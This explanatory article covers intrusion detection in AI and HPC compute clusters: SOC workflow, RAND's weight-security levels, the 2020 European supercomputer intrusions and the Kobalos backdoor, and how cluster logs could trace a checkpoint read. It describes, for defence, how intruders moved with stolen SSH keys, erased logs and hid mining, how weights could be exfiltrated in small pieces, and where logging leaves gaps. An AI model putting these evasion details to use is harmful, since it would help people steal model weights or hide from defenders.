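# Security operations and intrusion detection in AI compute clusters

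## What an AI cluster is and what security operations do in it

An AI cluster is a group of servers, most of them with graphics processors (GPUs), connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one problem as a single machine. Companies and laboratories use these clusters to train AI models and then to serve them, which means running them to answer users' requests. Security operations is the continuous work of collecting records from computers and networks, looking for signs of intrusion, investigating them and responding. Large organisations usually give this work to a team called a security operations center (SOC). An AI cluster differs from the systems a SOC protects at a bank or hospital in what there is to steal, how much data moves on an ordinary day, and how little computing time is available for monitoring.

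Some intruders only want to use an organisation's expensive GPUs without paying for them. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists this abuse among the threats to supercomputers and notes that these systems also hold sensitive research data, personal information and intellectual property.

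Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are a more concentrated target for theft because whoever holds them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, describes how much more it takes to produce weights than to use stolen ones. Producing them takes training data, algorithmic work and enormous amounts of computing, with reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using stolen weights takes hardware to run the model, at an estimated cost in 2024 of under half a cent per thousand tokens, and knowledge of the model's architecture, which a thief might work out from the weights. The thief's copy also runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

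Know-how is also valuable, but it is harder to protect with sensors than model weights, which are files a SOC can monitor. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of it on.

### The parts of a cluster

Guo and colleagues divide a supercomputer into access, management, computing and storage zones. Their scheme covers machines that train AI models on GPUs, and it describes an AI cluster well enough.

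People enter through login nodes, the servers where they type commands, prepare their work and submit it. Each server in the cluster is called a node. Clusters often also have data transfer nodes, which only move large files in and out. In the scheme of Guo and colleagues, the access zone is the only one with a direct connection to outside networks, so attacks from the internet arrive there first. Traffic into this zone does not always pass through a conventional firewall, because firewalls slow large transfers. Many sites therefore put their transfer nodes in a separate network segment with its own security rules.

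Software called a scheduler, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, normally picks the machines that run a user's job. It takes a request for, say, 64 nodes over two days, finds free ones and starts the job. Investigators can use its records to tie activity on a particular node to a particular account. Schedulers are also targets because they act on behalf of users and hold high privileges, which an intruder who takes one over can inherit. The scheduler runs in the management zone, together with the servers that configure the nodes and store the logs.

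The GPU nodes do the computing. Each typically holds eight GPUs, and a cluster may have a handful of nodes or tens of thousands. *Securing High-Speed AI Networks* (Thornton, 2024) describes how GPUs exchange data over dedicated links such as Nvidia's NVLink within a node, and over InfiniBand or a variant of Ethernet with similar abilities between nodes. A slower, ordinary network usually carries the administrators' traffic. Guo and colleagues strongly favour keeping these networks physically separate, partly because it makes each one easier to monitor.

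Storage is also on the fast network. Clusters generally use a parallel file system, which spreads data over many servers so that thousands of nodes can read and write at once, at speeds of up to terabytes per second. Training jobs keep their checkpoints there. These are saved copies of the weights that let a job resume after a failure, and each is usually split into many files called shards. In most parallel file systems, the operating system of each node that mounts the storage enforces the access rights, so a rogue machine that mounts it has complete control of all the files. Guo and colleagues add that, depending on configuration, administrator rights on one compute node may amount to administrator rights on all of them. An intruder in an office network often needs several hops to get from the first machine to the valuable one, which defenders call lateral movement, but in a badly configured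 cluster one hop may be enough.

Finally, a cluster has links to the outside. Researchers download software and data, and jobs copy results to other sites. A cluster that serves a model to the public also has to send out answers all day. This legitimate traffic often amounts to hundreds of gigabytes per day, according to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. Defenders can cut a training cluster off from the internet, though this makes it less convenient to use, but a public service has to stay connected.

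### From event to response

The SOC works from telemetry, the records that systems emit about their own activity. Each entry records an event, such as a login, a program starting, a file opening, or a connection between two machines. Nearly all events are harmless. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from a US not-for-profit company, warns that most organisations generate more data than a SOC can process, and that collecting too much overwhelms analysts while collecting too little leaves them without the records they need. SOCs usually manage this data with a security information and event management system (SIEM), a central store that gathers logs from many sources and correlates them.

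If an administrator's account logs in to a storage server at 3 a.m. from a laptop it has never used before, the server records the login as an event and forwards it to the SIEM. A rule there compares the event with the account's history and raises an alert, a notice that someone should check whether anything is wrong.

An analyst then performs triage, which means deciding whether the alert is real, how urgent it is and who must act. She might check whether maintenance was planned that night, whether the laptop belongs to the company, and what else the account did in the following minutes. A phone call to the administrator may settle it. If he has a new laptop and was replacing a broken disk, she closes the alert and perhaps adjusts the rule. If he did not log in, she has an incident, and its urgency depends on what the account can reach.

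Response begins with containment, which here means suspending the account and cutting off the laptop. Investigators then find out how the intruder got in and what else the intruder touched, remove the access, and restore the affected systems. MITRE advises SOCs to write down incident categories, response steps and escalation paths beforehand, and to get a charter, signed by executives, that defines their authority. The question of authority comes up quickly in a GPU cluster because isolating one node can halt a training job that spans thousands. An analyst on a night shift needs to know whether she may do that and, if not, whom to wake.

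Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. RAND reports that most advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-resourced groups that settle quietly into a network, go undiscovered for years.

### Rules, baselines and where the sensors sit

NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) remains a reference for the basic vocabulary of detection. NIST drafted a revision in 2012 but retired it unfinished, and a decade later described the comments on that draft as no longer applicable to current technologies or threats.

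Signature detection compares each event with a list of signatures, which are patterns that correspond to known threats. It works very well on attacks that are already known. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* gives examples of signatures such as an operating system log entry whose status code shows that someone has switched off the machine's auditing, and an e-mail attachment with the name of a known piece of malware, "freepics.exe". If the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe", the signature no longer matches. New attacks, disguised attacks and many variants of old ones also get through because they match no signature.

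Anomaly detection flags deviations from a model of normal activity, which machine learning often builds from past records, according to LIMSWiki's *Intrusion detection system*. It can catch attacks that nobody has described, but it also flags harmless new activity, which is common in research clusters, such as a new project, a new user, or a job ten times larger than last week's. Its quality depends on how stable normal activity is.

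Both methods make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an alert on harmless activity, and a false negative is an attack that raises no alert. Tuning a detector to reduce one usually increases the other. Many organisations accept more false positives in order to miss fewer attacks, which takes up analysts' time. Because real intrusions are rare, even an accurate detector may produce mostly false alarms. People who close harmless alerts all day eventually stop reading them carefully. SOC staff call this alert fatigue, and it can lead them to miss an attack that the detector flagged.

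The choice of where to put the sensors is separate from the choice of method. Network monitoring records traffic between machines, often as flow records, which list the machines involved, the time and the number of bytes sent, but not the content. Endpoint monitoring records activity on the machine itself, usually through endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which logs process, file and network activity, raises alerts and can isolate the machine. A flow record might show that a server sent 40 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address, while EDR might show which program sent the data, under which account, and which files the program had opened just before. MITRE therefore rates endpoint data as generally more informative for both detecting and confirming intrusions.

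Endpoint software takes processor time from the machine it monitors, and an intruder with administrator rights may be able to switch it off. A network sensor is out of that intruder's reach, but it can't read the content of encrypted traffic. The 2007 guide recommends combining network and endpoint monitoring in most environments, which is still sound advice, though both have problems in GPU clusters.

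### What is different in a GPU cluster

Large copies are routine in an AI cluster. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, and jobs regularly write checkpoints of this size, read them back and move them to other storage. The 2007 guide gives copying a large database onto a user's laptop as an example of a suspicious transfer, which it would be in an office. In a cluster, a rule that raised an alert on every terabyte copied would raise alerts constantly.

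RAND treats the size of weights as an advantage for the defender because terabytes are hard to copy unnoticed. This advantage seems real at the boundary of the cluster, where a terabyte leaving for an unknown address should stand out, but much weaker inside it. Even at the boundary, a thief can split the transfer across many servers. Rinberg and colleagues describe 10,000 compromised servers each leaking one ten-thousandth of the weights at the same time. For the two-terabyte model, that is 200 megabytes per server, too little to trip a threshold on any single machine, and the theft could be over before a person had read the first alert. By contrast, a leak that takes days or weeks gives a response team a chance to step in.

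Then there is delay. Training proceeds in steps. In each step every GPU works on its own share of the data, and then all of them combine their results before any can go on. The slowest machine sets the pace. Take an invented job on 1,000 nodes with one-second steps, and let some background program freeze each node for 50 milliseconds once every 100 seconds, at random moments. Each node loses 0.05% of its time, which nobody would notice on a web server. But the chance that a given step passes without a freeze anywhere is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Practically every step therefore takes 1.05 seconds, and the job runs 5% slower, a hundred times the loss on a single machine. (If all the nodes froze at the same instant, the loss would drop back to 0.05%.)

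This is why cluster operators distrust software that is acceptable elsewhere, though the slowdown from monitoring varies considerably between tools. Guo and colleagues observe that supercomputer users may value security only as long as it does not noticeably slow their research. They recommend measuring each tool's performance penalty and applying different controls to different types of node, so that a login node need not follow the same rules as a compute node.

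The hardest problem is that much of the traffic bypasses the point where security tools collect their data. On an ordinary server, programs send data through the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the machine's firewalls and EDR agents attach there. GPU clusters instead use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine's network card reads or writes another machine's memory directly. The kernel helps set up the connection, but the data then bypass it. Guo and colleagues warn that RDMA traffic loses the kernel's protections, and that the technology's speed, novelty and complexity make suspicious activity hard to detect. Thornton goes further and calls conventional firewalls and intrusion detection systems largely blind to this traffic.

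The scheduler still records which job held which nodes. Opening a checkpoint file also generally leaves a trace, even when the data then travel over the fast network, because parallel file systems typically run their client software as a kernel module. Defenders have to combine such sources to work out what happened, and security products designed for offices do not always help. Guo and colleagues note that remotely mounted storage may disable some security tools, and that installing forensic software on every compute and storage node is unreasonable.

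### RAND's five security levels

How much of this an operator needs depends on the expected attacker. Most discussions of weight security now use the scale in RAND's report, which defines five security levels (SLs) by the class of attacker a system can probably stop. SL1 stops amateurs, SL2 stops most opportunistic attempts by professionals, SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups. SL5 is meant to stop the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. For monitoring, SL2 calls for logging all sensitive interactions with the weights, SL3 adds automated anomaly detection and continuing manual review, and SL4 adds hardware protection for the logs.

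The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some held that SL3 measures would suffice against anyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND itself judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which is written specifically for AI datacenters.

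## The 2020 intrusions into European supercomputers

RAND's levels sort attackers by skill and resources, but the intruders who moved through Europe's supercomputers in the spring of 2020 got in with ordinary users' logins. High-performance computing (HPC) centres run these machines, which have the same parts as an AI cluster and are shared by researchers from many institutions. In May 2020, at least a dozen of them in Britain, Germany and Switzerland closed to users within about a week. Most of what the centres published was short and more informative about dates than methods.

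### The shutdowns

On Monday 11 May the team behind ARCHER, Britain's national research supercomputer, shut off all logins. SecurityWeek's *Cyberattack Hits ARCHER Supercomputer in UK* (2020) quotes the team's explanation, a "security exploitation" on the login nodes. Jobs already running or queued continued on the machine's 118,080 processor cores in Edinburgh, but users could not submit new ones. The team also decided to revoke every password and every key for SSH (Secure Shell), the standard program for logging in to a remote Linux machine.

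German centres closed in the same week. bwHPC's *IT security incident*, a notice from the network of university clusters in Baden-Württemberg, listed five systems as unavailable: bwUniCluster 2.0, ForHLR II, JUSTUS, BinAC and Hawk. Two belonged to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), which blamed stolen user accounts, according to DefenseMirror's *Supercomputers in Research Institutes across Germany, UK Hacked*. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich confirmed an incident on 14 May and cut off outside access to the affected machines. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* reported that the research centre at Jülich shut down three systems, including its flagship JUWELS. The article also lists incidents in Dresden, Freiburg and Switzerland, and cites a SPIEGEL journalist's count of at least nine attacked supercomputers in Germany.

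Some sites stayed open. GWDG, the computing centre in Göttingen, told its users in *Information* that it had looked for traces of the attack, found none and saw no need to shut down.

*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) gives the fullest account of a response. James Davenport, a mathematician and computer scientist at the University of Bath, was incident commander for Balena, a university machine with 3,000 cores and about 400 users. A warning about ARCHER reached Bath's HPC manager, who was on paternity leave and forwarded it at 23:23 on 11 May under a vague subject line. The team assembled at 13:36 the next day. At 18:07 Davenport let the team block outgoing connections, although the system administrator had not yet seen signs that anyone had gained full control. The administrator changed that view on the afternoon of 13 May and told users at 15:27 that Balena was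 offline.

Forty hours had passed since the manager forwarded the warning. Bath had no plan for an HPC incident, and its mail system had been filing the team's messages about the incident as spam. ARCHER's warning had come from Jülich through the German and then the British branch of Cray, the company that built ARCHER. Davenport also complains that the UK's regional centres kept information to themselves, which left universities without a regional connection much worse off than Bath.

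ARCHER reopened on 21 May and Balena on 22 May, but KIT's machines stayed closed until mid-June. At Leibniz, SuperMUC-NG kept running jobs while it was closed to users. On 4 June the centre's newsletter, LRZ (2020), said that users could soon retrieve their results again, though only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record that the operators of Isambard, a regional machine in England, took it offline without any evidence of intruders. ARCHER's *SP Report 3Q2020* (2020) gives utilisation of 82% for the quarter of the incident and 92% for the next, but the incident's effect is hard to isolate because a power outage also disrupted the service that spring.

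### How a login at one centre opened the next

SSH accepts either a password or a pair of keys. The user keeps the private key and places the public key on every machine she wants to reach. The program that creates the pair prompts for a passphrase to protect the private key, but allows an empty one.

Davenport describes British research computing in 2020 as a pyramid, with about 40 university machines at the bottom, about six regional ones above them and ARCHER at the top. Users start at the bottom and work up, and the heaviest users collect accounts on as many machines as they can. For example, a doctoral student might have accounts at Bath, at a regional centre and on ARCHER. To copy files without typing passwords, she creates a key pair on the Bath machine, leaves the passphrase empty and installs the public key at the other two sites. An intruder who gains root (full administrator rights)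 at Bath can then read her private key and log in elsewhere as her. Her SSH files also list the machines she has visited, so the intruder can see where to try the key.

ARCHER's administrators could not have seen this weakness, because they hold only a user's public key, which doesn't show whether the private key has a passphrase or which machine stores it. If her university stores the private key carelessly, an intruder who steals it can log in to ARCHER. An intruder who then gains root there can use every unprotected private key on the system to log in to other sites.

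Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) reproduces an anonymous online post from 13 May in which a UK administrator described this pattern. The intruders used private keys without passphrases to move between systems, gained root on some of them and searched for more keys. The post deserves some trust because it listed two internet addresses that the security team of EGI, a European federation of research computing sites, published independently two days later.

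The EGI team agreed in its advisory that the attackers were moving between victims with stolen SSH credentials, but it was less sure how they stole them. In the passages that Duo's *Supercomputer Sites Still Struggling After Attacks* quotes, the team says that some victims, though not all, had found tampered SSH programs on their machines. Such a program can capture a password as the user types it, so a strong passphrase on every key would not have been enough.

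Investigators also did not publicly establish how the intruders gained root. The anonymous administrator suspected a Linux flaw from 2019. Davenport thinks it was probably a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers, but adds that people without access to classified information still don't know. Balena ran an old, frozen release of Linux that may have been open to known flaws as well, so its case doesn't settle the question. Updating it meant waiting for week-long jobs to finish, so Bath did so only about once a year.

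### Mining, erased logs and a missing motive

On 16 May the technology site ZDNet reported the intrusions under the headline *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*. Mining, which uses computing power to earn digital currency, did take place at some sites. Supercomputers offered attackers a lot of that power at someone else's expense, as AI clusters later did. The EGI team's advisory described attackers who used some of the compromised machines to mine the currency Monero and others to relay traffic. A malicious addition to the Linux kernel helped hide the activity. In at least one case the mining software ran only at night.

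The advisory also described a separate incident in which the intruders left two small programs. One gave them root whenever they ran it, and the other removed their traces from the log files. The same tools turned up in Britain. A warning that reached Bath late on 13 May included a checksum of the log cleaner, a short fingerprint computed from the file's exact contents, and it matches one of the eight that Cado Security lists for the cleaner.

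The checksums had little value as signatures because the attackers compiled the tools on their victims' machines, so each copy could have a different checksum. Davenport told his team to ignore them and look for the kind of file instead. The root tool was named ".fonts", and there is no legitimate reason to give a font file root rights. Searching for a file with that name and those rights finds every copy that keeps the name, and a broader search for unexpected programs with root rights would also find renamed copies.

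It is unclear whether the same people were behind both. The EGI team said that the incidents "may or may not be correlated", according to SecurityWeek. Both involved logins from the same compromised machine at a university in Kraków, which suggests a link. Cado Security also found that the attackers' mining server had shared a security certificate with a machine in China that appeared in both incidents. But the EGI team treated the Polish and Chinese machines as victims the attackers were using as stepping stones, so their locations are weak evidence of who was behind the logins.

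In a statement quoted in The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020), the University of Edinburgh denied that the ARCHER incident had anything to do with mining and said it had found no evidence of harm to research, client or personal data. The lack of evidence is limited reassurance, because the intruders had a tool for deleting it. Davenport was more careful at the time, telling his university's leadership that there was no evidence "either way" of whether anything was taken. He and others suspected that the mining might be camouflage.

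At Leibniz, state criminal investigators and prosecutors worked with a five-person team from the centre to find out who was responsible and whether they had stolen or falsified data. The centre's director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, dismissed both cryptocurrency mining and the theft of coronavirus research as "mere theories". The date of the first intrusion is also uncertain. G5 Cyber Security's *European supercomputers hacked in mysterious cyberattacks*, a summary of a press report, puts the first of seven attacks on 9 January. If that date is right and the attack was part of the same campaign, the intruders had about four months before the May shutdowns.

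### Kobalos

In February 2021 the security company ESET (2021) published an analysis of a different piece of malware, which it had found on HPC clusters and named Kobalos. Kobalos is a backdoor, a hidden way into a machine. It let its operators read and write files, run commands and relay connections through one infected server to another. It ran on Linux, FreeBSD and Solaris, and the code contained hints of versions for other systems.

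Léveillé and Sanmillan (2021), in *A Wild Kobalos Appears*, put the number of machines infected with Kobalos in the tens. They found the malware on HPC systems and university networks in Europe, at a large internet provider in Asia, and at a security software vendor and on government servers in North America. One of the supercomputers had almost a petabyte of storage.

Most of the infected machines that ESET investigated also carried a credential stealer. The attackers had replaced the SSH client with a version that recorded the user name, password and destination of each connection. When a researcher used it to log in to another university, the attackers got a working login for that university. Léveillé and Sanmillan think this may explain why so many academic networks were among the victims, though they never saw the original break-ins. Some of the machines also ran old, unpatched software,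 which was another possible way in.

ESET found the victims by scanning the internet for servers that reacted differently to connections from a particular port. Each internet connection has a port number at both ends, and the sender's is normally arbitrary. In the most common variant, Kobalos sat inside the SSH server program and took over only when a connection came from one specific sender's port. The server handled all other connections as usual. ESET's researchers connected from that port, noted which servers reacted differently, and notified their owners. The scan must have missed some infections because other variants called out to a control server or waited on a different port, so ESET's count is best read as a minimum.

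ESET declined to link Kobalos to the shutdowns of 2020. The security team at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had helped many of the affected sites and said that the use of Kobalos came before the other incidents. The earliest confirmed Kobalos victim dates from late 2019. The malware and methods also differed, and nobody could tie Kobalos to mining. Léveillé and Sanmillan describe three campaigns against HPC sites between the end of 2019 and mid-2020: Kobalos, the mining, and a third that was the most widespread but had "no payload identified", meaning that nobody found out its purpose. The EGI advisory with the root tool and log cleaner covers this third campaign, which fits Edinburgh's denial about mining.

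The main evidence that the campaigns are connected is that they share some internet addresses. Léveillé and Sanmillan find this odd, but after months of investigation they could not say whether it was a coincidence. Shared addresses are weak evidence here, since several groups may break into the same poorly protected university server.

### Which records would have shown the movement

An SSH server normally logs the time, account and source address of each successful login, plus a fingerprint of the key if one was used. With these records from three centres, an investigator could follow a stolen key from one to the next. EGI already asks member sites for this kind of evidence in its template *How to report a security incident*. The template's sample timeline lists SSH connections with their times and source addresses, including one from the compromised machine to a friendly site.

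Most individual log entries would have looked harmless, since the account was real and the key was valid, but the combination of details was unusual. A Bath student's account logging in from a server in Kraków justifies a phone call, and so does the same foreign address appearing on several unrelated accounts within hours. A single centre can check for both, but centres had to compare records to see the whole chain. Davenport's description suggests that they were slow even to exchange warnings.

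The log cleaner made the login records on a compromised machine unreliable. A centre that forwarded each record to a separate server as it was written would have kept a copy the intruders couldn't alter, unless they broke into that server too. Flow records from the centre's routers would have helped for the same reason. They don't show which account logged in, but they show that a login node in one country opened an SSH connection to a login node in another at 2 a.m. Many centres had little of this data. CERN and the other response teams found most HPC victims poorly prepared for forensics, especially for tracing activity.

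Kobalos would have been harder to spot in flow records, where an operator's connection looks much like any other SSH session. ESET recommended looking at the traffic itself, because real SSH sessions open with a short identifying message and the backdoor's sessions did not. Flow records usually include port numbers, so a centre that had kept them could also have searched past traffic for the source port that identified Kobalos connections, once ESET had worked it out. SSH runs over TCP, but newer versions of the credential stealer sent the stolen credentials over UDP. ESET suggested, in remarks quoted by Threatpost, that this may have been to avoid firewalls and TCP flow records, so a centre needs to record UDP traffic too.

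### What the centres changed

The centres agreed that old credentials had to be replaced, but they disagreed about which login methods to allow afterwards. KIT barred SSH keys when it reopened in mid-June, while Göttingen disabled password logins and kept keys, as GWDG (2020) announced on 15 May. Each policy protects against the theft of one type of credential but not the other. ARCHER required both a key with a passphrase and a new password when it returned to service, according to Duo's *Stolen Credentials Behind Supercomputing Attacks*. QMUL's *SSH tutorial* still gives the 2020 attack as the reason Queen Mary University of London requires both a password and a key.

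KIT's ban on keys seriously disrupted the work of researchers whose programs logged in automatically, since a script can't easily type a password. In August, KIT (2020) described the replacement. Users logging in by hand now needed a one-time code from an app or small device, at most once an hour. Automated jobs could use special keys without a code, but each key worked for only one command and needed the operations team's approval. All keys went through a central system, so the centre now knew which ones existed. ESET also recommended a second factor after its work on Kobalos. With a second factor, a stolen password or key is not enough to open a new session, though an intruder who already has root on a login node may still be able to misuse a user's open session.

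Bath reset the passwords of people who had used Balena between 3 and 15 May, in case the intruders had recorded them. It decided against resetting all 25,000 university users' passwords because online examinations were about to start, in the middle of a pandemic. Davenport later acknowledged that the team had not been clear enough about which users were at risk. He brought Balena back without knowing how the intruders had gained root access, so he could not be sure the updated system was safe from them. Balena's successor has two sets of login servers, so administrators can update one while users work on the other.

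## Following one checkpoint read through a cluster's logs

Login records can show that a stolen key opened a session, but not which files the intruder then read. Other logs in an AI cluster can help, though no single one is enough. In an invented example, a researcher's account starts an interactive session on one GPU node at 14:00 on a Tuesday and reads every shard of a 2 TB checkpoint, 512 files of about 4 GB each. At 10 gigabytes per second, the read takes a little over three minutes. The person using the account may be the researcher doing her job or an intruder with her stolen credentials.

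The session involves all four zones of the NIST architecture (Guo and colleagues, 2024). The account logs in through the access zone, the scheduler in the management zone gives it a node in the computing zone, and that node reads the shards from the storage zone. In that architecture, the management zone also holds the clock synchronisation service and the servers that process logs and alert administrators. The SIEM that receives the relevant logs may be outside the cluster.

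### NIST's advice on logging

NIST has since turned this architecture into a security overlay, which adjusts its general catalogue of security controls for one kind of system. Guo, Licata and colleagues published a draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, in May 2025. The final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) came out a year later and adapts 60 controls to supercomputers, including those that train AI models.

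Much of the draft's advice on logging is about reducing it. When a job runs on many nodes, each may log the same event, and the volume can slow the whole system. Guo and colleagues advise looking for duplicates, and they allow operators to drop other events if the risk is tolerable. They are more cautious about records of privileged actions, such as an administrator changing permissions, because cutting those may be riskier.

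The draft also ranks the zones, with management first, followed by access, storage and computing. This order makes sense on a shared research machine, where an intruder with administrator rights can do the most damage. It is poorly suited to weight theft, because the checkpoint read happens almost entirely in the storage and computing zones. The draft asks operators to allocate logging capacity according to their risks, so an operator with valuable weights has good reason to move checkpoint storage up the list.

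Operators can also lose logs by accident. Log volume can jump unexpectedly and overflow the system that collects it. Some compute nodes have no disk, so they can't store their records while the central log service is down. The draft therefore calls for early warning of logging failures and a quick response.

### What each log would record

The identity provider, the service that checks passwords and second factors, records the researcher's account, the login time and her device's address. The SSH server adds the fingerprint of her key. These records are the best evidence of who was at the keyboard, but they contain nothing about files. According to the draft overlay, supercomputer sites often don't make users log in again during a session, because that can interrupt debugging or a long download. The relevant login may therefore be old, and an analyst who searches only the hour before the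 read may not find it.

Slurm's accounting database has an entry for each job, with the account, project, nodes, number of GPUs, and start and end times. Here it would show an interactive job on one node, starting at 14:00. A site can also have Slurm sample how many bytes a job's programs read, but Slurm doesn't record which files they came from. It also doesn't record work that bypasses the scheduler, so if the researcher had read the shards from a login node, there would be no job entry. An SSH session opened directly on a compute node can also go unrecorded, unless the site uses a Slurm add-on that attaches such sessions to the user's job.

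Some clusters use Kubernetes, which runs programs in pods, groups of one or more containers. Requests to create, change or enter a pod normally go through a central API server, whose audit log can record who made each request, when and from which address. If the researcher opens a shell in a running pod, the log records that, but not what she types inside. Reads from a mounted file system don't go through the API server, so they aren't logged there either. For batch jobs, a built-in controller creates the pods and its name appears on those entries, so the analyst has to trace them back to the person who submitted the job.

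The parallel file system can record the most important event, the opening of each shard. In Lustre, a widely used parallel file system, a node opens a file through a metadata server, then fetches the data from separate storage servers. For each open, Lustre can log the file, the time, the user's account number, the node's network address and a job ID. The researcher's read would produce 512 of these entries from one node in just over three minutes. The entries show that the node opened the files but not how much of each it read. Lustre's storage servers can count bytes per job, but not per file.

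The account number in these entries is only as trustworthy as the node that sent it, because an intruder with root on the node can act under another user's number. The node's address is better evidence than the account number.

Operators often keep older checkpoints in object storage, a service that programs fetch files from over HTTP. If the researcher reads a copy there, the service can log the account or role that made each request, the file, the source address and the number of bytes sent. This is the most complete of the logs for a single read. It can also be long, because programs usually fetch large files in pieces. Reading the 2 TB checkpoint in 64 MB pieces would create about 31,000 entries.

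Flow records of traffic between the object store and the node would show 2 TB arriving at one address, but not the file names or the account used. If the shards come over InfiniBand, ordinary routers produce no flow records because the traffic doesn't pass through them. Process-level records on the node could show which program read the shards, and flow records at the cluster's boundary could show whether the data then left the cluster.

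### Joining the records

An analyst can combine the logs by starting from a storage entry, which lists a file, an account number, a node and a time. She uses Slurm's records to find which job held that node at that time, along with the job's account, project and size. She then finds the login behind the account in the identity log.

Software can do this continuously. *INSIGHT-HPC* (Kadel, Li and Chen, 2026) uses a similar join to find failing hardware. It expands each Slurm job into one row per minute for each node and attaches the sensor readings for that minute. Idle nodes get rows with zero active jobs, because a jump in power that is normal when a large job starts may be suspicious on an idle node. A security version could add the number of shards each node opened.

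The relevant comparison is an ordinary restart. Suppose a training job on 128 nodes fails and restarts from the same checkpoint, with each node loading its own part of the model.

| | Restart of the training job | Interactive read |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The training team's service account | The researcher's own |
| Job | Batch job on 128 nodes, minutes after a similar job failed | Interactive job on one node |
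| Shards opened per node | 4 of 512 | 512 of 512 |
| Data read per node | 16 GB | 2 TB |
| Afterwards | Training resumes and the job writes new checkpoints | No new checkpoint |

Both read 2 TB in total, so an alert on total volume couldn't distinguish them. The number of shards per node can, but only if the analyst knows how the training program loads its checkpoints. In some programs, one node reads everything and passes it on to the others, so a restart would look much more like the interactive read. The baseline therefore has to be specific to each program.

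An unusual read may still be legitimate. Engineers use single nodes to convert checkpoints to another format, reduce their precision or verify that a copy is intact. A quick test of the full model is less plausible, because a node with eight 141 GB GPUs has about 1.1 TB of GPU memory, too little to hold the weights at full size. The analyst would still need to ask the researcher what she was doing and check whether the node sent the data anywhere.

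Joining the logs also reveals contradictions between them. Under the draft overlay, users may reach only compute nodes the scheduler has assigned to them. If the storage log shows the researcher's account opening shards from a node that Slurm had assigned to someone else, the analyst has a reason to investigate, even if the read was small. Comparing the node's address with the scheduler's record could expose an intruder who used her account number on another machine.

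Supercomputing centres are still working out how to do this. *HPC STX Outbrief* (Lee, 2025) summarises a meeting of about 60 security specialists from some 15 organisations involved in US government supercomputing. They discussed tracing network traffic to individual users as one task for a SOC. One question still open for the community was "what events are the most valuable?"

### Gaps in the records

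When engineers share a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, matching the logs by user no longer identifies who read the checkpoint. If ten engineers can use the training team's account, the storage log records the same account number for all of them, and an interactive read has the same user in the log as the reads made each time the training job restarts. MIT had a similar problem with its administrators. HPCwire (2023) reports that the university took away their direct root access and had them use root rights through sudo, a command that keeps an audit trail of their actions. An AI developer could do the same for service accounts by having engineers log in as themselves before switching to the shared account.

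The most useful storage records are often switched off. NIST's general control on event logging, which STIGViewer reproduces, says that an organisation may want its systems to be able to log every file access but turn this on only in specific circumstances, because of the burden on performance. By default, Lustre does not log file opens, and cloud providers commonly leave logs of individual reads off until the customer enables them. The effect of logging on performance is hard to predict. Participants at the meeting Lee summarised found that the performance of Linux's audit system depends on the workload and the order of its rules.

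Auditing only the checkpoints produces far fewer log entries than auditing everything. A training job that reads its data from millions of small files would generate millions of entries, most of them useless to a SOC. A job that saves a 512-shard checkpoint every hour creates 12,288 files a day, and a restart opens 512. An operator could put checkpoints on a separate file system, audit that system in full, and leave the training data unaudited.

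Log retention determines how far back an investigator can look. The draft overlay took its logging priorities from US government guidance based on a 2021 memorandum. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rescinded that memorandum in May 2026 with *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026). Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) quotes OMB's director criticising the old rules for requiring agencies to keep "vast quantities of logging data". The new memorandum is meant to support real-time event monitoring and later investigations, according to Edwards (2026) in *OMB Issues Updated Federal Cyber Logging Guidance*. FedScoop reports that the new minimum is six months of searchable logs and one year of retrievable logs.

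These rules bind federal agencies, and an AI developer that used them as a guide would be taking a risk. RAND reported that most advanced groups go undiscovered for years. If the developer learned of the theft 14 months after that Tuesday, it might no longer have that day's storage log. Checkpoint records take up so little space that keeping them for years costs almost nothing. The draft overlay encourages operators to decide how long to keep each type of log based on how sensitive and useful it is.

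Unsynchronised clocks cause errors that are easy to overlook. Suppose the researcher's job ends at 14:04 and another user's job starts on the same node at 14:05. If the storage server's clock runs five minutes fast, it stamps her 512 entries between 14:05 and 14:09, and the join attributes the whole read to the other user. Synchronising the clocks prevents this. Recording a job ID in each storage entry also helps, because the analyst can match on the ID instead of the time.

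Investigators should also be able to redo the join when they find such an error. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, the guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote for the new memorandum treats the output of AI tools as derived data and tells agencies to preserve its link to the original records. The same rule would help here, because a joined table is also derived data and nobody could correct the mistake about the other user without the original logs.

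### Monitoring that looks for faults

Large clusters already collect a lot of telemetry, but mostly to keep the machines running. In *Literature study on Operational Data Analytics frameworks in large-scale computing infrastructures*, Suman, Chu and Iosup (2026) review systems that analyse this data and ask what benefits they have brought for energy use and performance.

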